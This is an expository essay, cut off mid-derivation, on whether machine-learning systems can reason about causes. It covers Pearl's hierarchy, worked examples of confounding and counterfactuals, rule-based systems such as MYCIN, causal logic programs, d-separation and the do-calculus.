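# Whether Machine-Learning Systems Can Reason About Causes in Open-Ended Domains

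## What reasoning about causes requires

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as why a patient recovered, whether a higher price will cut sales, or whether a car would have crashed on a dry road. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the statistical study of such questions as the science of what follows from interventions, and note that it needs assumptions that the study of association does not. Computer programs have drawn correct causal conclusions for decades, provided that a person first wrote down the variables and the connections between them. Machine-learning systems, including today's chatbots and software agents, instead learn mostly from data. Researchers disagree about whether, in situations that nobody has formalised for them, such systems can find the relevant causes, predict what an action would change and work out what would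 have happened otherwise. Much of the disagreement depends on a few definitions, most of which come from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Causal models and causal graphs

A causal model is a set of variables with, for each variable, a mechanism that fixes its value from its direct causes and chance. Another common name for it is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the formal version, which has four parts:

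- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model explains;
- a function for each variable in V, of the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background factors that bear on it;
- a probability distribution over U, which is the source of all the chance in the model.

The direction of the function matters because a mechanism runs only one way, even though the equation can be solved in either direction. Rain wets the ground, but wetting the ground with a hose does not affect whether it rains.

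A causal graph is a drawing of a causal model in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. It leaves out the functions and the probabilities. The missing arrows represent the strong assumptions, because omitting the arrow from A to B means assuming that A has no direct effect on B.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X=x). The constant x replaces the function for X, and every other function stays the same. On the graph, the arrows into X disappear. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference between seeing and doing with two dice. An observer learns only their sum and difference. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is certainly zero. If somebody instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero is still 1/6.

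A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) repeats the standard example of hot weather, which raises both ice-cream sales and violent crime. Closing the ice-cream shops would not reduce the crime. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator, and a study that compares only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure will miss that part of the drug's effect. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting cases by it makes the two look related. When two dice are thrown, the first does not help predict the second, but among throws that add up to seven, the first determines the second.

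### Pearl's three kinds of question

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about which things occur together, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. The answer is P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where one observes x, which one can estimate from a large enough table of purchases.

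An intervention question, written P(y|do(x)), is about what an action would change, such as what would happen to floss sales if a shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Old sales records may include weeks when toothpaste cost twice as much, but Pearl and Mackenzie point out in *The Book of Why* that a shortage may have raised the price in every shop in town during those weeks. If only one shop chooses to raise its price, its customers can go next door.

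Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Pearl writes P(yₓ | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. His example is the salary Joe would earn had he finished college, given his two years of college and his current salary.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Bareinboim and colleagues have proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the next level up.

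### A treatment that looks harmful and helps

Suppose half the patients with a disease have a severe form and half have a mild one. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. For 1,000 patients, this gives the following counts.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
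|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The treatment helps patients in both severity groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall than untreated patients (58% versus 70%). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because severity, a confounder, makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely.

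To find out what the treatment does, imagine giving it to everyone. On the graph, severity (Z) has arrows to treatment (X) and to recovery (Y), and treatment has an arrow to recovery. The intervention erases the arrow from Z to X. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell then reason from what the erasure leaves alone. The share of severe patients stays the same, because treatment does not affect severity. The chance of recovery for a patient of given severity and treatment also stays the same, because the body responds to a drug in the same way whoever decided to give it. And in the altered model severity and treatment are independent. Write Pₘ for probabilities in that altered model. Then

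P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z Pₘ(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) Pₘ(Z=z | X=x)
= Σ_z Pₘ(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) Pₘ(Z=z)
= Σ_z P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z).

The last line is the adjustment formula. Every term in it comes from the hospital's ordinary records, so no experiment is necessary. With the numbers filled in:

- treat everyone: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%;
- treat no one: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%.

So the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. The misleading figures come from a similar sum, Σ_z P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z | X=x), which weights the recovery rates by the shares of severe and mild cases among the people who got that treatment. For the treated, those shares are 80% and 20%, which gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

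Whether to split the data by a third variable depends on that variable's causal role. If the numbers in the table stay the same but the rows now stand for a complication that doctors record a week after treatment, the row variable becomes a mediator. Treatment raises the risk of the complication from 20% to 80%, and the complication makes recovery less likely. Nothing influences who gets treated, so there is no arrow to erase and the raw comparison is the right one: 58% recover if everyone is treated and 70% if no one is. The same thousand records therefore support opposite advice, depending on whether the row variable affects treatment or treatment affects the row variable.

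More records would not show which graph is right either. Both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables, and Pearl notes that the assumptions of such a graph have no testable consequences in the data. Choosing between the two graphs requires outside knowledge, in this case that severity came before the treatment and the complication came after it.

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an invented population that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease, only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug when they see the symptom. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% would survive if no one did, because the drug saves resistant patients but eliminates the others'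 chance of survival.

### The firing squad

Pearl and Mackenzie explain counterfactuals with the example of a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals soldiers A and B, who both fire. Neither soldier fires without a signal, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner.

The story has questions at every level. At the level of association, if A fired, then B fired too, since only the signal makes either of them fire. At the level of intervention, if A decides to fire without waiting for a signal, the prisoner dies, but A's decision gives no reason to think that B fired, because it cuts the arrow from the captain to A. At the counterfactual level, the question is whether the prisoner, now dead, would be alive if A had not fired. The AI textbook chapter *Counterfactual Reasoning* sets out three steps for answering such a question.

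1. Infer the background facts from what happened. The prisoner is dead, so someone fired, so the captain signalled, so the court gave the order.
2. Change the one event. Set A to "did not fire", cut the arrow from the captain to A, and leave the court order in place.
3. Recompute. The captain still signals, B still fires, and the prisoner still dies.

The effect of the first step is easier to see when the story includes chance. In this version, the court gives the order with probability 50%, and A is nervous and will fire by accident with probability 10%, whether or not there is an order. If someone took away A's rifle beforehand, the prisoner would live with probability 50%, because he lives whenever there is no order. But once he is found dead, the probability that he would have lived had A not fired is about 9%. His death rules out the case in which there was no order and no accident.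 The remaining cases are an order (0.50) and an accident without one (0.05). A's restraint would have saved him only in the second case, so the probability is 0.05/0.55.

This first step is also why experiments cannot settle counterfactual questions on their own. Of the severe patients described earlier, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without. Perhaps 30% would recover either way, 20% recover only if treated, and 50% never do. Or perhaps 50% recover only if treated, 30% recover only if left alone, and 20% never do. Any trial of the treatment would give the same percentages in both cases. But the probability that a severe patient who recovered with treatment would also have recovered without it is 60% in the first case and zero in the second. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual?* makes the point with a game of dice, in which one has to know whether the replay uses the same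 roll or a fresh one.

### How neural networks and language models learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Training begins with more or less random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over millions of repetitions, the function comes to fit the examples. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it further on examples of good replies and by rewarding replies that people or automatic checks rate highly.

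No step in this procedure refers to causes. Pearl argues that a system which optimises some property of its observed data, with no reference to the world outside them, remains at the level of association however well it optimises. This argument applies directly to a network that learns from hospital records, but less directly to a language model, because the text it learns from is full of other people's experiments, explanations and regrets. The argument does not cover a system that acts and learns from the results, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for one's actions) at the second level, intervention.

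### Knowing causes and working them out

Causal knowledge consists of stored facts of the form "A causes B", which a person or a program can recall. Causal reasoning is deriving the answer to a causal question from structure or evidence, including in cases never met before. For example, a person can recall that smoking causes lung cancer, but usually has to reason to determine whether it caused the cancer of a particular patient who also spent twenty years around asbestos. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar distinction between general causal relations and causes in a concrete situation. The two distinctions differ slightly because one patient's case may resemble many others closely enough that recall is sufficient.

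Pearl and Mackenzie propose a "mini-Turing test" for judging from a machine's answers whether it can reason about causes. The machine receives a simple story, encoded in any convenient way, and has to answer the causal questions that a person could. A machine might cheat by storing a list of answers, but they reply that ten variables with two values each already allow some 30 million different questions, and that with more variables the number soon exceeds any possible memory. A machine that answers them all must therefore hold a compact representation, such as a causal model, and a procedure for deriving answers from it.

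The count rules out the list, but it does not rule out a language model. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that causes may be invisible in data, but causal words are visible in text, so a system that learns only which words go together could still learn to answer questions about firing squads correctly. ChatGPT already did well enough on such questions that Tiehen expected a successor to pass. In Tiehen's view, that would expose a fault in the test, because the system would be relying on people who can act and imagine and who wrote down the results. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that a model that has read about cups falling off tables after a push has learned the link between pushing and falling as an association between words, and that for many questions this is enough to pass for human causal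 reasoning.

Both arguments establish only a possibility. A network that has to predict a great deal of talk about causes might do so most efficiently by working the answers out, so test scores have to be read with both possibilities in mind. Zhao and colleagues report that language models do very well on short multiple-choice items and much worse on long texts in which an event has several causes of different strengths. The drop is consistent with the models using a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. But it is equally consistent with long texts with many causes being harder even for a system that does reason. A more telling study in the same survey found that performance fell sharply when researchers inserted incorrect statements into the text, though the models it tested were tiny by present standards.

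### What "general" adds

In the mini-Turing test, someone else encodes the problem for the machine. The inference engine that Bareinboim (2025) describes is also given its model, along with a query and data, and returns whether the assumptions and the data determine an answer. A symbolic reasoner, meaning a program that applies fixed rules of inference to statements a person has written, can do this flawlessly without being able to identify which variables belong in the problem. An open-ended domain is one in which the variables, the possible causes and the useful evidence are not listed in advance. Bareinboim and colleagues, drawing on developmental psychology, describe infants as starting in this situation: a child has to discover what objects there are and how they affect one another, and tests its guesses by interfering with things.

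General causal reasoning requires more than correct inference from a given model. The reasoner also has to choose the variables. If the hospital's records had not included severity, the adjustment formula could not have corrected for it, and the valuable step would have been to suspect that doctors treat the sicker patients first. A general reasoner also has to cope with unfamiliar mechanisms, such as a drug that helps at a low dose and harms at a high one, when nothing it has encountered before behaves that way. When two explanations fit the records equally well, it has to look for an observation or experiment that would distinguish them, for instance by finding out when the complication arose.

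Finally, reasoning about causes requires transfer between domains, which is difficult even in a modest case. If a second hospital has the same disease and the same drug, but its doctors treat 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, recovery is 82% among the treated and 40% among the untreated. A system that learned the first hospital's pattern would expect 58% and 70%, both badly wrong. The effect of treating everyone rather than no one is still 15 points, because only the doctors' choice of whom to treat has changed. Pearl claims more generally that a machine cannot be expected to perform well in changed conditions unless it can locate the change, and that associations alone do not show which mechanism changed. Transfer from medicine to, say, engine repair is harder still, because the variables change too and only the method carries over.

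The table sets out what would count as evidence that a system meets these demands.

| Demand | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing variables | The system asks about severity, or something equivalent, when the records omit it, and ignores columns that have no bearing | It succeeds only when the question lists the variables or the arrows |
| Unfamiliar mechanisms | It answers correctly about invented mechanisms, including ones that contradict everyday experience, and changes of name or wording make no difference | It falls back on what usually happens, or its answer shifts with the phrasing |
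| Seeking evidence | It picks tests whose results would differ between the explanations still in play, revises its view, and reports when the data cannot settle the matter | It repeats uninformative tests, keeps its first guess against the results, or declines to answer when the evidence suffices |
| Transfer | It keeps the mechanisms that still hold and changes only what differs | Its accuracy collapses when correlations change and mechanisms do not |

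Fluent explanations are very weak evidence that a model can reason about causes, since its training text contains many of them. High scores on published tests are also very weak evidence, because the training data may include the test items or other output from the program that generates them, a problem called contamination. Caution by itself proves nothing either. Zhao and colleagues describe some models that report causes where there are none, and others, from the Qwen family, that often answer that the information is insufficient when the text contains enough.

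People are poor at quantitative causal problems, as Pearl and Mackenzie concede, yet nobody concludes that people cannot reason about causes, so a system's mistakes should be judged by their pattern. A reasoner with limited capacity should fail more often as the number of variables or steps grows. A system that relies on shortcuts should fail when a problem's surface details change but its structure stays the same, even if the problem is small. If a system succeeds by writing and running a statistics program, the system as a whole deserves the credit, provided that the system, not the person who set the task, chose the variables and drew the causal arrows between them.

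## Causal reasoning written as if-then rules, from the 1970s

In the 1970s, some programs for medical diagnosis calculated the probability of each disease from the patient's findings. Others followed if-then rules that recorded what specialists knew. One of the most influential of these rule-based "expert systems" was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the 200 rules it had in 1975. By 1978 it had almost 500. One rule applies when the laboratory has not identified an organism for certain but knows that it is rod-shaped, aerobic and gram-negative (it does not keep a standard purple stain). MYCIN then concludes, with a certainty of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

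MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing a case of meningitis, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about the organism, then the rules that could settle their conditions, and so on until it had to ask the doctor a question. The doctor could reply WHY. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. Typing WHY three times brings up the chain of rules behind the question. If the patient is not a compromised host, then they are not immunosuppressed, and if they are not immunosuppressed, then they have not received corticosteroids. The last rule says that in bacterial meningitis, having received corticosteroids is evidence for E. coli (0.4) and, more weakly, for two other bacteria.

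Clancey wanted to teach medical students with these rules, but found that MYCIN could list its steps and not justify any of them. One rule kept it from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A doctor who knows the reason can tell when to break the rule, for example if a child will probably die without the drug, but MYCIN could not because it had only the rule.

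Pearl (1987) notes in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* that MYCIN's rules always led from evidence to hypotheses, but Clancey found that the causation behind them could run either way. A rule that infers a disease from a symptom goes from effect to cause, while the steroid rule goes from cause to effect, because steroids weaken the immune system and so make infection more likely. Both rules had the same form inside the program, and the rule language gave rule writers no way to mark the difference.

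### The sprinkler and the rain

A program that only diagnoses can get by without marking the difference. One that also has to predict, for instance to plan an action, needs rules from causes to effects as well. Consider three rules of thumb about a lawn, each of them reasonable:

- If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet.
- If it rained, the grass is wet.
- If the grass is wet, it rained.

If the program is told that the sprinkler was on last night, it concludes that the grass is wet, and from the wet grass it concludes that it rained. It therefore treats the sprinkler as evidence of rain, which is absurd.

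One remedy is to write the exception into the rule, as in "if the grass is wet, it rained, unless the sprinkler was on." Some of MYCIN's rules do this. In one, a rash of tiny red spots is evidence for Neisseria, one of the bacteria that cause meningitis. Leukaemia can also produce the rash, so the rule applies only if the patient does not have leukaemia.

Pearl gives two reasons why adding exceptions to rules does not work in general. First, the list would be unmanageably long. A rule that infers rain from wet grass would need exceptions for hoses, burst pipes and dew, among others. Second, exceptions block good inferences along with bad ones. In Pearl's example, a child who can read is probably over seven, and a child whose father is a professor of English can probably read. To avoid concluding from his father's job that a boy called Joe is over seven, one might add an exception for professors'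 children. But if a test shows that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, he is probably over seven whatever his father does, and the exception would block that conclusion.

It matters how the program came to believe that Joe can read, or that the grass is wet. Pearl therefore labels each rule as causal (fire causes smoke) or evidential (smoke is evidence of fire), and labels each belief by its source. A belief is evidential if it comes from observation or from an evidential rule. It is merely expected if every route to it ends in a causal rule. Pearl allows three ways of combining rules and beliefs and deliberately leaves out a fourth, shown in the last row of this table.

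| Rule in the program | Belief in P | What the program may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| P causes Q | Expected | Q, as expected |
| P causes Q | Evidential | Q, as expected |
| P is evidence for Q | Evidential | Q, as evidential |
| P is evidence for Q | Expected | Nothing |

If someone saw the sprinkler running, the belief that it was running is evidential. The causal rule then yields wet grass only as an expectation, which cannot trigger the evidential rule from wet grass to rain. The program can still predict that anybody who walks across the lawn will get wet shoes. If instead someone notices that the grass is cold and shiny, wet grass becomes an evidential belief and the program may infer rain. Loops do no harm, because a chain that contains a causal rule never ends in an evidential belief, so the program can go from rain to wet grass and back without producing new evidence.

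The labels do not cover every case. Suppose that someone both saw the sprinkler running and felt the wet grass. The wet grass is then both expected and evidential, and the three rules would let the program infer rain even though the sprinkler already accounts for the water. To prevent this, Pearl considers letting a known cause block every evidential rule that starts from its effect. For example, if a car won't start, the battery is probably dead, but not if the starter has burned out. People can tell that the burned-out starter blocks the inference because it is a cause of the failure, without storing a list of such exceptions with every explanation. A wife's report that the car won't start makes the failure just as believable, but the report is evidence of the failure, so it supports inferring that the battery is dead.

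However, blocking is right only for strong causes. Missing spark plugs fully explain why a car won't start, but if the plugs are just old, the battery could still be dead. Likewise, the father's job makes it more likely that Joe can read, but it should not cancel the result of a reading test. So the program needs at least a rough measure of how strongly each cause produces its effect. Probabilities provide one, and Pearl recommends checking purely logical systems against them.

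### What an action leaves unchanged

Rules about actions run into two further problems. The frame problem is how to state and deduce everything that an action does not change. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, imagines a man walking from one place to another in a room that also contains a robot and a cat. People assume that the walls keep their colour, but a program has to derive it. With 100 actions and 100 facts, specifying which actions leave which facts unchanged could take up to 10,000 statements. The qualification problem is how to list everything that must be true for an action to have its usual effect. Pulling a trigger fires a gun provided that there is a bullet in it, the powder is dry, the firing pin is intact, and so on, with no clear end to the list.

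In the 1980s many researchers hoped to handle both problems with default rules, under which facts persist and actions work unless something abnormal happens. Logicians call such systems nonmonotonic, because a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested these systems in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* on what became known as the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots Fred.

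Fred should die from the shot. The defaults are that a loaded gun stays loaded and that a living person stays alive, and a history counts as possible if none of its exceptions is superfluous. In the intended history, the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred, which is one exception. In another history, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, which is also one exception, and Fred survives the shot without any further exception. Both histories count as possible, so the defaults imply only that either Fred died or the gun became unloaded. Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem arises whichever of the logics one uses and however one represents time.

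A human reader rejects the strange history, in which the gun becomes unloaded, because nothing unloaded it. McCain and Turner built this idea into the logic in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (1995) by requiring every change to have a cause. Two years later, their *Causal Theories of Action and Change* offered a more general language that also covers simultaneous actions and things that change by themselves. One motive was that plain constraints on what is possible omit the direction of causation. For example, the constraint that a lamp is on exactly when its switch is up does not specify whether moving the switch changes the lamp or removing the bulb moves the switch.

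Bochman and Lifschitz (2015), in *Pearl's Causality in a Logical Setting*, explain the language, in which a rule A ⇒ B means that A causes B. For any complete history α, Δ(α) is the set of conclusions of all the rules whose conditions hold in α. The history is acceptable if it is the only one in which everything in Δ(α) holds, so the things that happen in it are exactly those that have a cause.

Persistence itself can then be a cause. Let time 1 be just after the loading, time 2 just after the wait and time 3 just after the shot, and take it as given that at time 1 the gun is loaded and Fred is alive. The rules that matter are these, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

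- loaded₁ ∧ loaded₂ ⇒ loaded₂
- ¬loaded₁ ∧ ¬loaded₂ ⇒ ¬loaded₂
- similar pairs for Fred's being alive, from each time to the next
- shoot ∧ loaded₂ ⇒ ¬alive₃

In the strange history, the gun is unloaded at time 2, so that fact needs a cause. The only rule with that conclusion requires the gun to have been unloaded at time 1, but it was loaded then, so the history fails. In the intended history, persistence causes the gun to be loaded at time 2 and the shot causes Fred's death, so every fact has a cause.

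The program gets the right answer because whoever wrote the rules listed everything that can unload a gun. If a bystander quietly takes the bullets out and no rule covers bystanders, the program will still conclude that Fred died. The qualification problem leads to much the same difficulty. *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning* (Bochman, 2023) treats a default as an assumption that one must accept unless there is a cause for its opposite. If one assumes in this way that the gun works, the rule about shooting stays short and every way for a gun to fail becomes a separate rule, but somebody still has to think of each one.

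### Causal models as rules

The same notation can express a causal model in full. Take a structural equation A = F, in which A is a true-or-false variable and F is a formula built from its direct causes. Bochman and Lifschitz translate it into two rules, F ⇒ A and ¬F ⇒ ¬A. A background variable U gets the rules U ⇒ U and ¬U ⇒ ¬U, so that it can be true or false without further explanation. For the firing squad, with U for the court's order, C for the captain's signal, A and B for the soldiers' shots, D for the prisoner's death and ∨ for "or", the rules are:

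- U ⇒ U and ¬U ⇒ ¬U
- U ⇒ C and ¬U ⇒ ¬C
- C ⇒ A and ¬C ⇒ ¬A
- C ⇒ B and ¬C ⇒ ¬B
- A ∨ B ⇒ D and ¬(A ∨ B) ⇒ ¬D

Bochman and Lifschitz prove that the acceptable worlds under such a translation are exactly the solutions of the equations. This example has two solutions, one in which the court gives the order and everything else follows, and one in which nothing happens. To make soldier A fire regardless of the captain, one deletes the two rules whose conclusion is A or ¬A and adds A as a fact. In the altered program, if the court gives no order, A still fires, B does not, and the prisoner dies.

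The arrow ⇒ obeys nearly all the laws of ordinary logical inference. The important exception is that a statement does not automatically cause itself. If it did, every fact would have a cause, so requiring every fact to have one would not rule out any outcome, including the one in which the gun is mysteriously unloaded.

Programming languages such as ProbLog add chance to rules of this kind. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, give a program about a road beside a sprinkler. With shorter names, it looks like this:

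```
0.5::warm.   0.7::s.   0.1::r1.   0.6::r2.
sprinkler :- warm, s.
rain      :- warm, r1.
rain      :- \+ warm, r2.
wet       :- rain.
wet       :- sprinkler.
slippery  :- wet.
```

The first line lists independent chance events with their probabilities. In every other line, the part before `:-` is true if the part after it is, a comma means "and", and `\+` means "not". There is a 50% chance that it is the warm half of the year. In that half, the sprinkler is on 70% of the time and it rains 10% of the time. In the cold half, the sprinkler is always off and it rains 60% of the time.

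To intervene on the sprinkler, cutting it off from its usual causes, one deletes every clause that has `sprinkler` before the sign, which in this program is only the second line. Adding the fact `sprinkler.` then switches the sprinkler on. Switching it off requires no addition, because ProbLog treats anything as false unless a clause makes it true. One can now use the program to answer Pearl's three kinds of question about a slippery road.

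- Association: someone sees that the sprinkler is off. This makes the cold half of the year more likely, and the road is slippery with probability 48%.
- Intervention: someone switches the sprinkler off. This reveals nothing about the season, so the probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%.
- Counterfactual: the sprinkler was on and the road was slippery. Had the sprinkler been off, the road would have been slippery with probability 10%, because the running sprinkler shows that it was the warm half of the year.

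Kiesel and colleagues handle the counterfactual by duplicating the program, with one copy for what happened and another for what would have happened. Both copies use the same chance events. This makes the program larger and slower to run. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, instead keep a single copy and rewrite the clauses that mention the altered variable, which cut running time by about 35% in tests on artificial programs. They also point out that a rule can contain placeholders, so one line stating that a target is hit if a soldier fires at it covers any number of soldiers and targets, whereas plain structural equations must treat each pair separately.

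Rules that form a loop require more care. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) describe two neighbouring houses, each of which catches fire if the other burns. If these rules are read as equations, they have a solution in which both houses burn although no fire started, because each fire accounts for the other. The usual way of interpreting logic programs excludes this solution by requiring every true statement to trace back to something outside the loop. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that this interpretation predicts the effects of interventions soundly as long as no loop passes through a "not".

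When a loop does pass through a "not", the standard calculation can go wrong. In an example from Rückschloß and Weitkämper's 2026 sequel, Anna and Kilian are at home when the doorbell rings. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers the door if the other does not. When both hear the bell, there are two possible outcomes, and the standard method gives them equal weight, so Anna answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The example then adds two children at the door, Lukas and Martina. If Anna answers, one of them eats a bar of chocolate. If Kilian answers, neither does. There are now three possible outcomes when both adults hear the bell, and Anna answers in two of them, so equal weights raise her probability of answering to 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, it drops back to 5/12, so a decision about chocolate has changed the probability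 of who answers the door. Working through the program in causal order, settling who answers before considering who eats, fixes this and gives 5/12 throughout.

### What people still have to supply

If-then rules can hold a complete causal model and answer all three kinds of question from it, so the form is not itself a defect. Anyone can trace an answer back through the rules that produced it, and the answer is correct if the rules are correct and the method of calculation suits them. But a trace contains only rules that somebody wrote, so it cannot reveal that a rule is missing.

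People also supply the vocabulary for the rules. MYCIN described its patients, cultures, organisms and drugs with 65 clinical parameters, and Shortliffe calls it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything clinically relevant.

People also had to judge relevance. MYCIN's developers ordered the conditions in a rule partly to control which questions the program would ask. One rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17, so that doctors are not asked whether a small child drinks. Clancey notes that the link between the two conditions is a social fact, and that MYCIN had no record of why they were in that order. These judgements were sensible, but the program could not have made them for a new disease.

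The largest attempt to supply all this by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its staff enter everyday knowledge and rules of thumb as explicit statements, and an inference engine deduces what follows from them. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, emphasise that users can inspect every step of even a long argument from Cyc, including the source of each piece of knowledge. They also report that Cyc can reason in real time in a much more expressive logic than most such systems use. These are advantages over a language model, which produces plausible text with no guarantee that it is correct. Yet after almost forty years of work on Cyc, Lenat and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with that of language models. Such a combination, for example a language model that writes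 rules for a solver to run, still depends on whether the model can choose the right variables and causes, which Cyc's staff had always done themselves.

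## Causal graphs and the case that pattern learning cannot find causes, 1988 to 2018

Pearl's labels for causal and evidential rules kept a running sprinkler from counting as evidence of rain, but they failed when someone had also felt the wet grass. In 1988 he published a more general solution, in which the arrows of a graph determine which facts are relevant to each other and probabilities determine how strongly. Over the next thirty years, researchers used such graphs to work out the effects of actions from ordinary records, and to recover part of a causal graph from data. Pearl also based his case against the machine learning of the time on this work.

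### Reading independence from a graph

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, describe a Bayesian network as a graph in which each variable stores its probabilities given its parents. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

The ProbLog program about the slippery road fits this form. The season affects the sprinkler and the rain, either of them wets the road, and a wet road is slippery. The network needs 11 separate probabilities, while a full table for the same five yes-or-no variables needs 31.

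The test for relevance is d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"). A path is any route along the arrows, in either direction. A set of known variables S blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path runs through a member of S that is not a collider on that path;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects is in S.

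If a set of variables S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S whatever the probabilities in the network. Geiger and colleagues note that if S does not d-separate two variables, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent given S, so the criterion identifies every independence that the graph guarantees. Their algorithm finds every variable that S d-separates from a given variable, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

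Two paths connect the sprinkler and the rain, one through the season and one through the wet road. Knowing the season blocks the first path. The wet road is a collider, so the second path stays blocked until someone learns something about the road, such as that it is slippery. With the program's numbers, it rains 10% of the time in the warm half of the year. Learning that the road is slippery raises the probability of rain to about 14%. If the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 10%, and if it was off, rain is certain. The network gives these correct results without a list of exceptions to the rule about rain.

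### Whether data can answer an intervention question

The adjustment formula could correct for severity because the hospital had recorded it. If the hospital had not, could the remaining records still show what the drug does? In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls the answer to a causal question identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same observed probabilities must also give the same answer. He had introduced the do-calculus in 1995 to decide whether an answer is identifiable. Each of its three rules depends on a d-separation test in an altered graph.

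1. Ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X and out of Z.
3. Ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X and into those members of Z that do not lead to W.

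One applies the rules until no do( ) remains. The resulting formula contains only quantities that one can estimate from the records.

Suppose that the hospital did not record severity but did take a blood test. The drug works only by blocking an enzyme, which it does in 90% of treated patients. In 10% of untreated patients the enzyme is blocked anyway. Severity still affects who gets treated and who recovers, but it has no effect on the enzyme. Half the patients receive the drug, and the records show these recovery rates:

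| | Enzyme blocked | Enzyme active | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 58% | 40% | 56% |
| Untreated | 82% | 70% | 71% |

Bareinboim and colleagues give the following derivation for graphs of this shape, written here with X for treatment, Z for the enzyme and Y for recovery.

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), do(z)) P(z | do(x)), by rule 2
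= Σ_z P(y | do(z)) P(z | do(x)), by rule 3
= Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′), by rule 2 and by adjusting for treatment

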